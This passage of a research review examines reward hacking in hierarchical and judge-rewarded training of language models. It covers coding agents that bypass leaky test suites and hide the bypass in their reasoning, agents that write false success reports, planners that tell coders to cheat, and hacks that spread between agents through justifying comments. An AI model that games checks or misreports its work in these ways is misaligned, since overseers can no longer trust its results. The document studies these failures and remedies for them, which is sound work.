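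Advani measured how well judges could tell false claims of success from true ones, using the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any of the prompts tested, even when the prompt contained the full task specification. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs that ended with confident language, regardless of the outcome.

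The judges in Advani's test included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer leading models. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with GPT-6 Astra in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of 435 reports from real coding sessions. These claims included faulty technical explanations as well as false claims of success.

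In one conversation, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but its new routine discarded every command it was meant to run. Yang and colleagues' detector splits a report into claims and searches the earlier record for evidence of each. It scored 93 percent on a measure that balances performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Requiring evidence for each claim seems to help, at least with reports from agents that have not trained against the detector.

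Training against a judge is a harder test of the judge, because the executor can adapt to its mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on verdicts from a model that watched video of each attempt. The reward for fitting a nut onto a peg rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

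Gumbsch and colleagues reduced these errors by rewriting the judge's instructions automatically and testing each version on a few human or scripted demonstrations. Their score for a set of instructions gives correct rejections 100 times the weight of correct acceptances. A judge can therefore score well by rejecting everything, so they repeated the search from several starting points and kept the best result. The new instructions improved learning on several simulated tasks and on a real robot.

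Language models can also satisfy a judge through wording alone. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run in which the model ended up producing only short, empty openings to an answer, which the judge kept rewarding. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a self-improving agent for finding software defects raised its judge's score by adopting the judge's phrasing, but its precision stayed the same. Yang and colleagues cite a model that was trained to predict the output of software tools and learned to insert assurances of success. Its judge scores rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

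#### Which flaw training finds

A judge can have many flaws that an executor never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that training first exploits the flaw with the greatest exposure:

exposure = N × (rate at which the model produces the pattern) × (rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it)

where N is the number of responses per training step. Suppose N is 256. An empty phrase that appears in 1 percent of responses and fools the judge 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3 rewarded responses per step. A phrase that appears in 3 percent and fools the judge 50 percent of the time has an exposure of 3.8, so training should find it first although the judge is better at rejecting it.

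Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only six. The theory predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, a pattern that fooled the judge more often took over later.

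A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether executors would learn to exploit it. One judge graded 97.9 percent of a standard set of answers correctly, compared with 93.3 percent for the model it was built from. But on hard problems, executors learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs, and the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted particular empty phrases much more often.

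Exploitation happened only on hard problems, possibly because GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when few other attempts succeed. A false pass has an advantage of about 2.65 if it is the only success among eight attempts, but about 0.58 if five others also pass. An executor given a subgoal slightly beyond its ability is therefore especially likely to learn to produce false passes.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data. Without this, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and the model exploited none of them in 300 training steps. The experiment helps explain which available flaw training reinforces, but it gives little evidence of how soon an ordinary model would find one.

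### Training coders on tests they can bypass

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied test suites. They trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 difficult programming problems, using 500 steps of GRPO, and kept 163 problems for testing. They then put the trained models into teams with other agents.

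Submissions were scored by a "leaky" evaluator, which ran the tests in the same place as the model's files and had three known weaknesses that let a submission pass without solving the problem. Passing earned four points if the response also contained a reasoning section, and correct formatting earned up to one more. Hu and colleagues used a strict evaluator, which ran the code separately and compared the code's answers with the expected ones, only to audit the results. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained an exploit for one of the three weaknesses, passed the leaky evaluator and failed the strict one. A manual check of 400 confirmed hacks found no errors.

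The method follows Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), in which reinforcement learning on coding tasks led a model to exploit weaknesses it already had information about. Hu and colleagues likewise supplied this information in one of two ways. They either described the bypasses in a model's instructions or first trained it on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the bypasses and described their use as misaligned. Smyth and colleagues add that the learned hacking in Anthropic's study led to broader misbehaviour, and that standard safety training removed this misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

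All four models learned to hack, whether their knowledge came from their instructions or from documents they were trained on. When the descriptions were in their instructions, the models passed the leaky evaluator increasingly often, but their pass rate under the strict evaluator stayed near zero. Instructions that forbade hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. The models trained on documents often did not mention the bypass in their written reasoning. The reasoning hid or disguised about 30 percent of the two Qwen models' hacks and nearly all of the Llama and Gemma models' hacks.

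The strict evaluator also produced false passes. The Qwen models passed it mainly because their code contained memorized answers to particular tests. These submissions do not count as confirmed hacks, so the figures below probably understate the cheating.

#### From a planner to a coder

Hu and colleagues next used two of the trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as planners. Each wrote a plan in ordinary language, and a coder without the hacking training implemented it. The table gives the percentage of the 163 test problems on which the coder submitted at least one confirmed hack. The last three columns show the results with the Qwen model as planner.

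| Coder | Clean planner, plan revised | Hacking planner, one attempt | Hacking planner, fixed plan | Hacking planner, plan revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 16.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 12.9 | 17.4 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0 | 13.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With a fixed or revised plan, the coder had up to 16 attempts per problem, so part of the increase over one attempt comes from having more chances to hack. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the planner's revisions, which nearly doubled the hacking rate for Llama-3.3-70B but made almost no difference for the three closed models. The Gemma planner had much less influence. With it, Llama-3.3-70B hacked on 0.8 percent of problems in one attempt and 4.9 percent with revisions.

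The Qwen planner instructed the coder to cheat in nearly three-quarters of its plans, and did so openly in 99 percent of those. With one attempt per problem, even Llama-3.3-70B hacked far less often than that, so coders often ignored the advice, failed to implement it or solved the problem properly. But some capable models followed explicit instructions to defeat the tests, although their own prompts called for correct solutions.

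Hu and colleagues trained the source models as coders and gave them no further training as planners. The experiment therefore shows that a habit learned from an executor's reward can reappear when the same model plans, but not that rewarding a planner for executor success teaches it to write hacking plans. This matters for systems such as HiPER and Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent, in which one model has both roles.

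#### Why orchestrators chose the hacking coder

In another experiment, an orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four coders, a hacking model and three clean ones. The orchestrator had instructions to get correct solutions at low cost, and it could see each coder's past submissions, size, cost and pass record under the leaky evaluator. Several orchestrators chose the hacking coder more often than they chose an untrained version of the same model with the same listed size and cost. The preference also appeared without information about size or cost.

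A coder's pass rate counts false passes as well as real ones. Suppose one coder solves 50 percent of problems and passes the tests only on those, while a second solves 10 percent and bypasses the tests on another 70 percent. Their pass rates are 50 and 80 percent. An orchestrator that chooses coders by pass rate will send every problem to the second. The share of problems actually solved will fall from 50 to 10 percent, but the choice will appear correct because the recorded pass rate will be 80 percent.

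The orchestrators could have noticed the bypasses by reading the past submissions, so the mistake was avoidable despite the pass record. They were not trained in this experiment, but a planner rewarded for executor success on the same tests would have a direct incentive to make the same choice.

Hu and colleagues gave an aggregator one submission from each of four coders, along with the test results, and had it write a final solution. When the hacking coder and a clean coder had both passed the tests, the final solution was almost never a hack. When only the hacking coder had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 as aggregator delivered a hack in 23 or 43 percent of cases, depending on which model had written the hack.

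#### When a hack spreads through shared work

Coders can also pick up a bypass from other agents' code. Hu and colleagues arranged coders in a chain, in which each coder saw k passing submissions from the previous one, written for other problems. If hacks are rare at first, each link in the chain multiplies their share of the passing submissions by roughly

propagation factor = k × θ / u

Here θ is the probability that a coder hacks after seeing exactly one hack among its k examples, and u is the probability that it passes after seeing none. The formula assumes that coders hack only if they have seen a hack.

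Suppose k = 5, θ = 0.10 and u = 0.25, and 1 percent of the shared submissions are hacks. A coder then has about a 5 percent chance of seeing a hack, so about 0.5 percent of its attempts are hacks, while 25 percent pass without hacking. Hacks therefore make up about 2 percent of the submissions it passes on, twice the original share, which matches the factor of 5 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 2. On easier problems with u = 0.80, more attempts pass without hacking, so the factor falls to about 0.63 and the hacks die out.

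Hu and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.40 (95 percent interval, 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the hacked examples contained comments justifying the bypass. Without such comments, the factor was below 1. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain without further training.

Hu and colleagues then tested the theory by adding correct solutions to the shared pool. The formula predicted that hacks would stop spreading once these made up about 53 percent of the candidate submissions. Hacks spread when no solutions were added, persisted at 36 percent, and declined at 53 and 69 percent. These results support the formula, at least for this model and this bypass.

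### Self-review and separate verifiers

Hu and colleagues tested two remedies on teams with the hacking Qwen planner. In self-review, the coder had to decide before each submission whether its code solved the problem or only got past the tests, and rewrite it if necessary. This reduced hacking in every coder tested, but most still produced some confirmed hacks, perhaps partly because models judge their own actions leniently. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly identified the bypasses as hacks when asked factual questions, but when the questions were about using them itself, it sometimes described them as a way to prevent hacking.

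The other remedy was a separate verifier, a model that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. Most verifiers blocked most hacks, but most also accepted more hacks when told that the automated tests had passed. When a submission is hacked, that pass is false, so the message misleads the verifier with the result of the check it is supposed to correct. A verifier that never sees the test result has to judge the submission by its code alone.

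In another experiment, verifiers returned their objections to the planner and coder, who could then try again. Every verifier reduced the number of hacks in the final solutions, and several eliminated or nearly eliminated them, even though they saw the test results. But these strict verifiers also rejected some correct solutions. Here a wrong rejection led to another attempt, but if the verdict were a training reward, the rejection would make a correct solution less likely.

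Wrong rejections can also weaken a verifier's protection against spreading hacks. If it accepts a share h of hacks and a share n of other passing submissions, the propagation factor becomes

k × θ / u × h / n

A verifier that accepts 20 percent of hacks and 90 percent of other submissions lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's factor from 3.40 to about 0.76, so hacks die out. One that accepts 20 percent of hacks but only 50 percent of other submissions lowers it to 1.36, so hacks continue to spread. The second verifier rejects the same share of hacks, but it also rejects many of the honest solutions that would have outnumbered them.

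## Whether rewarding only the final result prevents the failure

Because rewarding completed subgoals causes so much trouble, designers could instead reward the planner only when the agent solves the whole task. In the earlier example, this reward ranks the three subgoals correctly, with the working patch first and the file listing last. The planner earns nothing extra for a useless subgoal, however easily the executor completes it, or for splitting a useful subgoal into ten parts.

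Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Embodied Planner-R1, on two text simulations, ALFWorld for household tasks and ScienceWorld for science experiments. The reward was 1 if the simulator's state met the task's conditions and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for formatting or brevity. They write in the introduction that this reward prevents reward hacking, but later only that it can lower the risk. Training raised the model's score from 31.1 to 97.8 percent on ALFWorld and from 22.1 to 79.9 percent on ScienceWorld.

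A sparse final reward can therefore train a capable agent, but the main experiments do not test whether it prevents hacking, because they include no version trained on subgoal rewards. The model also writes no explicit subgoals, only a thought and an action at each turn. It can end an episode by declaring that it is done, but it is rewarded only if the simulator confirms that the task is complete, so it has little to exploit.

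In ScienceWorld, the average number of actions per episode fell from about 20 to 12.5, and actions that the simulator rejects almost disappeared after 50 training steps, although nothing penalized them directly. Each episode allowed only 30 actions, so wasted actions made failure more likely. The training formula also divides each run's contribution by its number of steps, which favours short successes, as in ReMA.

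### Where the argument breaks down

The argument assumes that the final check is accurate. In the coding experiments described earlier, the reward depended on the whole problem, and all four models still learned to bypass the tests. Dropping subgoal rewards removes false passes on subgoals, but the final check can still pass a wrong result.

Rewarding only the final result also does not discourage useless subgoals that leave the success rate unchanged. If a planner creates an empty notes file in every run, training reinforces the habit after each success and weakens it after each failure, and the two effects cancel on average. The habit can therefore survive from before training, or grow by chance. If the habit slightly lowers the success rate, training discourages it only weakly. Suppose creating the file uses up a few steps and lowers the success rate from 50 to 49 percent. This difference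 would reach twice its standard error only after about 20,000 runs with the file and 20,000 without it.

A strong executor makes the planner's contribution harder to detect. Si and colleagues point out that a capable executor can do its own planning and earn a high reward despite a poor plan. GRPO compares plans for the same task, so the problem is the smaller difference in reward between plans, not the high reward itself. For example, a weak executor might succeed 30 percent of the time with a poor plan and 60 percent with a good one, while a strong executor might succeed 95 percent of the time with the poor plan and 98 percent with the good one.

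Finally, a long task involves many decisions but yields only one reward, so the reward for a successful run doesn't show which subgoals helped.

### HiPER: credit at the boundaries between subgoals

Peng and colleagues address this last problem in HiPER, where one model both plans and acts. At every turn the model chooses to keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, writes out the subgoal, and then chooses an action. The switches divide the run into segments, one per subgoal. A critic, a separate model that predicts future reward, estimates both the value of a state where the model is about to choose a new subgoal and the value of a state given the current subgoal.

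The planner's credit for a subgoal starts from

δ = reward during the segment + γᵈ × V(end of segment) − V(start of segment)

where d is the number of turns the segment lasted and γ is the discount factor. If reward arrives only at the end of the task and γ is close to 1, δ is an estimate of the gain, Δ(g), from a single run. Within a segment, the critic's predictions give each action credit in a similar way. The last action's credit depends on the predicted value at the start of the next segment, which connects the two levels.

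HiPER compares the predicted value of switching to a new subgoal with that of keeping the current one. For the value of switching, it uses the average value of the subgoals the model would choose, so the comparison can favour either keeping or switching. Option-critic's rule compared the current option with the best available one, so it could only push towards stopping.

However, HiPER also adds the δ of each later segment, multiplied by a further factor of λ = 0.95 for each segment in between. The table shows the effect in an invented run that repairs the Django bug, with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting.

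| Subgoal | Predicted success, before and after | Credit from one advantage for the run | δ | HiPER's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a failing test | 0.30, 0.45 | +0.70 | +0.15 | +0.65 |
| Create an empty notes file | 0.45, 0.45 | +0.70 | 0 | +0.52 |
| Write the patch | 0.45, 1.00 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.55 |

In this run, the notes file receives nearly as much credit as the patch. If the patch had failed, the file would have received about −0.43. Success was 45 percent likely at that point, so the file's credit averages zero across successes and failures. HiPER therefore mainly reduces noise, and Peng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the credit given to actions, assuming perfect predictions. Training still does not discourage a useless subgoal that leaves the reward unchanged. A smaller λ would separate the subgoals better within each run but would rely more on the critic's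 accuracy.

#### Results and an extra penalty

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER solved 97.4 percent of tasks on ALFWorld and 83.3 percent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The best earlier method in the comparison, GiGPO, solved 90.8 and 75.2 percent. Part of HiPER's advantage over ordinary training comes from its output format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, PPO solved 68.2 percent of tasks with a standard prompt and 81.3 percent when the model also had to write subgoals and switching decisions, while HiPER solved 95.3 percent.

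HiPER is poor evidence that rewarding only the final result is enough to prevent the failure. Its main text attributes the learned planning to outcome-only rewards, but an appendix describes an added penalty for every turn on which the model keeps its subgoal. The penalty is meant to prevent degenerate behaviour such as committing to one subgoal for a whole episode. Without it, HiPER solved only 76.6 percent of tasks with the smaller model, fewer than PPO in the same format. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 per turn, it solved 90.9 to 95.3 percent.

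The penalty also creates an incentive to switch at every turn to a reworded version of the same subgoal, since an agent could avoid the penalty that way. The reward for success is 10, so if both use the same scale, keeping a subgoal for 20 turns at a penalty of 0.3 per turn would cancel more than half of that reward. The model apparently did not learn to switch at every turn, since it switched often early in training and later learned to keep subgoals for several turns.

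Peng and colleagues describe the subgoals as meaningful, but their evidence is switching rates and sample runs, not a measure of subgoal quality. In one sample, the agent's subgoal is "find and cool a cup". It searches three countertops and picks up the cup, then switches subgoals before cooling it. The behaviour is sensible, but it leaves the subgoal unfinished. HiPER doesn't check for completion, and the final reward is the same whether or not the agent completes the subgoal before switching.

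### HIPIF: penalties for visible mistakes

*HIPIF* mainly addresses a different problem, that an ever-longer history makes it harder for an agent to keep track of its task. Its agent also uses one model for planning and acting. When the model judges a subgoal complete, the software replaces the record of that subgoal's steps with a short summary. Success earns 10 and failure 0, and the training software subtracts 0.1 from a step's score in three main cases:

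- The subgoal names no object or location that appears in the environment.
- The subgoal ends on a failed action, such as one that returns "Nothing happens", in a run that goes on to succeed. Eventual success would otherwise hide such a subgoal.
- The same action brings the same observation for the third time under one subgoal.

A fourth penalty applies to badly formatted output. These rules only subtract reward, so they give the planner no reason to add trivial subgoals, but they also leave most degenerate subgoals unpenalized. For example, "Open drawer 1" names a real object and succeeds, even if the drawer has nothing to do with the task. A subgoal that names one real object and one imaginary object also passes the first rule. The count of repeated actions restarts with each subgoal, so the agent could escape the third penalty by switching subgoals.

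The software normalizes scores within each group of runs, as GRPO does, so the effect of a 0.1 penalty depends on the other runs in the group. If half the runs succeed and earn a reward of 10, the standard deviation is about 5 and the penalty lowers a step's advantage by only 0.02. If every run succeeds and a tenth of the steps incur the penalty, the standard deviation is only 0.03, so the penalized steps have an advantage of −3 and the others +0.33. The penalties therefore matter most when all runs succeed or all fail, which is when a final-result reward alone provides no training signal.

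The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, including tasks from VirtualHome, another household simulation.

| Model and version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, full method | 96.1 | 63.3 | 64.8 |
| 3 billion, final result only | 90.3 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| 3 billion, no subgoals | 73.9 | 46.9 | 43.1 |
| 7 billion, full method | 99.2 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 7 billion, final result only | 91.4 | 62.8 | 69.2 |
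| 7 billion, no subgoals | 87.5 | 59.9 | 63.5 |

Subgoals were still useful after training on the final result alone, since both models did better with them than without. But the version without subgoals also lacks the summaries of finished work, so the subgoals may account for only part of the improvement. The penalties helped in every comparison, but the ablation removes them all at once, so it cannot show which ones mattered. Without them, the smaller model averaged 20.7 steps per ALFWorld task instead of 16.5, which fits the expectation that a final-result reward leaves some wasted steps.

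### Rewarding a plan for the help it gives

Another way to improve the signal is to measure how much a plan helps an executor with the original task, by comparing the executor's final results with and without the plan.

Si and colleagues use such a comparison in EAGLET, described earlier, where a strong and a weak executor, both frozen, attempt each task with and without the plan. A useless plan can still earn a reward, because a plan counts as helpful whenever the guided attempt scores higher than the unguided one. Suppose an executor solves a task half the time on its own. With a useless plan, the guided attempt succeeds and the unguided one fails in 25 percent of comparisons. With a plan that raises the success rate to 70 percent, this happens in 35 percent. The better plan still earns more reward on average, as it would with a plain completion reward. The main change is that the planner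 no longer gets any reward for tasks the executor always solves alone.

EAGLET's speed multiplier penalizes useless subgoals more directly. At the chosen setting, each additional step divides the reward by 1.2, so a useless subgoal that takes two steps lowers a successful plan's reward by 31 percent.

With GPT-4.1 as the executor on ALFWorld, EAGLET's plans raised the average score from 75.5 to 84.0 percent. A planner trained only on whether one executor completed the task, without the comparison, the second executor or the multiplier, reached 81.5 percent. Removing only the multiplier gave 83.2 percent, so the comparison and the second executor together account for about 1.7 points. These differences are small. If the test in unfamiliar rooms used the usual 134 tasks, the full method solved about four more of them than the version with the plain reward.

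Han and colleagues measure help more precisely, by averaging over several attempts with and without the planner's reasoning. Their reward multiplies the difference in success rate by a quality score, so a useless plan earns nothing on average, however well written it is. But when a plan lowers the success rate, the reward is negative, and a higher quality score makes it more negative. Among equally harmful plans, the badly written ones therefore receive higher rewards.

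The quality score comes from a model trained on 6,000 groups of reasoning texts. Each group contains one good solution to a problem and several copies with deliberate flaws, such as a missing special case or an arithmetic slip. On mathematics problems, the full reward beat a final-result reward by 4.5, 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points with three different models. For two of them, the final-result reward alone produced most of the improvement, raising accuracy from 46.5 to 64.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.7 to 22.1 percent for Llama3.1-8B.

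Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) use a looser test in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*. Their planner, a 7-billion-parameter "decomposer", splits a mathematics question into subquestions. A second model then attempts the original question several times with the subquestions in its prompt. The decomposer earns 1 if at least one attempt is correct and its output has the required format, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't take into account how the second model does without the subquestions, so useless subquestions earn a reward whenever that model would have found the answer anyway.

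Chen, Qin and their co-workers then used the subquestions to train a reasoner. When it failed too often on a question, they had it try again with the subquestions, then trained it to reproduce the successful solutions without seeing the subquestions. The reasoner averaged 26.5 percent accuracy on eight sets of problems, compared with 23.4 percent for ordinary GRPO. The subquestions evidently contained some useful guidance, at least for this purpose.

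### Subgoals that contain the answer

A planner rewarded for helping an executor may help most by solving the problem itself and writing down the answer for the executor to copy. Such a subgoal has a large gain, so it is not degenerate as defined earlier, but the planner and executor no longer divide the work, as also happened in the system whose executor learned to return blanks. This leakage is also a problem if the subquestions are meant to teach another model to reason, because copying an answer requires no reasoning.

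Chen and colleagues give an example of leakage. The problem is to find how many students in a class of 50 are in both the mathematics club and the science club, given that 28 are in the first, 21 are in the second and 6 are in neither. A variant of the decomposer writes out the whole calculation in its "subquestion", including the answer, 5. This variant was trained without a format reward, and it was rewarded for the success of single attempts instead of for at least one success among several.

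The change from single attempts to several could strongly affect whether training favours leaked answers. Suppose the decomposer solves a question correctly 60 percent of the time and the second model always copies its answer. Eight attempts then include a correct one only 60 percent of the time, because the copies are all the same. If the decomposer instead gives a vague hint and the second model succeeds in half of its independent attempts, at least one of eight is correct 99.6 percent of the time. The hint therefore earns more reward when one success in eight is enough, even though the leaked answer earns more on single attempts (0.60 against 0.50).

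This is only a possible explanation, because the variant differs from the full method in both parts of the reward. The same calculation also suggests that the full method may favour vagueness. For the question about the clubs, the full method's first subquestion asks how to manipulate the information "to apply principles of set theory for a solution", which would suit almost any question about overlapping groups.

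Chen and colleagues searched the decomposer's output on four sets of problems for phrases such as "Answer:" and "Answer is", and found none. This is weak evidence against leakage, because the printed example of a leak contains neither phrase. The length of the output is stronger evidence. The decomposer wrote about two subquestions per problem, averaging 50 to 60 tokens in total, which leaves little room for a full solution, though a short hint could still contain the crucial number.

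Han and colleagues include "non-leakage" among the five qualities that their scoring model rates for programming problems, but the penalty for leakage may be too weak. Suppose the five ratings count equally and the executor solves a problem 50 percent of the time without help. A plan without leakage that raises this to 60 percent and gets a perfect quality score receives a reward of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.35. A plan that contains most of the code, raises success to 65 percent and gets a quality score of 0.8 receives 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.385. The mathematics rubric has no rating for leakage, and a complete solution would satisfy its ratings for correct calculations and support for the answer.

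In EAGLET, Si and colleagues' method, the example plans used before reinforcement learning could leak information from completed tasks. A language model wrote these plans after seeing a successful run of each task, so a plan could name the drawer where the agent found an object. A filter removed plans that made either executor do worse, but it would keep a plan that named the drawer or a useless plan that did no harm. The trained planner sees only the task instruction, so it cannot look up an object's location in a new room. It could learn to guess common locations, but EAGLET's plans improved GPT-4.1's score more in unfamiliar rooms (11.2 points) than in familiar ones (5.7 points), so memorized locations are an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

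### Repair that hides a poor first plan

A system that can repair failed plans weakens the final-result signal in the same way a strong executor does. Zhang and colleagues discuss this for the system described earlier that translates planning tasks into PDDL. In that system, the Actor writes the translations and the Editor repairs the ones that fail. If the Editor becomes very good, final success hardly depends on the Actor's first attempt.

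Suppose one Actor writes a solvable translation 30 percent of the time and another 80 percent, and the Editor repairs 95 percent of failures. The final success rates are then 96.5 and 99 percent, so a 50-point difference in first attempts shrinks to 2.5 points in the result. In general, a repair rate of r multiplies the difference by 1 − r.

Zhang and colleagues therefore reward the Actor for the success of its first translation, before any repair, and add a weighted score from the Judge, which predicts that success. They reward the Editor for final success and penalize it for each repair. This restores the difference in reward between good and bad first attempts, as far as the search program can tell them apart, but the Actor still has an incentive to write easier goals.

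#### Does sharing one model limit reward hacking?

The three roles share about 95 percent of the model's parameters, and Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why this should limit reward hacking. They consider a small change of fixed size to the Actor's parameters and ask how much it can raise the Actor's reward beyond what improved correctness explains. The largest such gain is roughly

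- σ√P if the Actor is a separate model with P parameters
- at most on the order of σ√h if the roles share a model and only h parameters belong to the Actor alone

where σ is the typical size of the hacking incentive along one parameter. The square roots arise because the best small change follows the gradient, and a random gradient with n independent components of size σ has a length of about σ√n. If the three roles split the remaining 5 percent of parameters equally, h is one-sixtieth of the total, and sharing reduces the maximum gain by a factor of about 7.7.

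The theorem needs strong assumptions. It applies only to very small changes, and it assumes the incentive to hack is equally likely to point in any direction in parameter space. It also excludes every change that affects the Judge or the Editor, and assumes that any change to the shared parameters would affect at least one of them. Real training instead adds the three roles' objectives together, so it can accept a change that slightly harms the Editor if the Actor gains enough.

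The Judge also provides less protection than the theorem suggests, because it is trained to predict whether the search program will succeed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the Judge's score tracks correctness only if solvable translations are usually correct. In the earlier experiment that rewarded only solvability, solvability and correctness disagreed on at least 14 percent of tasks. A change to the shared parameters that makes the Actor drop a condition from the goal could therefore raise the Actor's reward without making the Judge's predictions less accurate.
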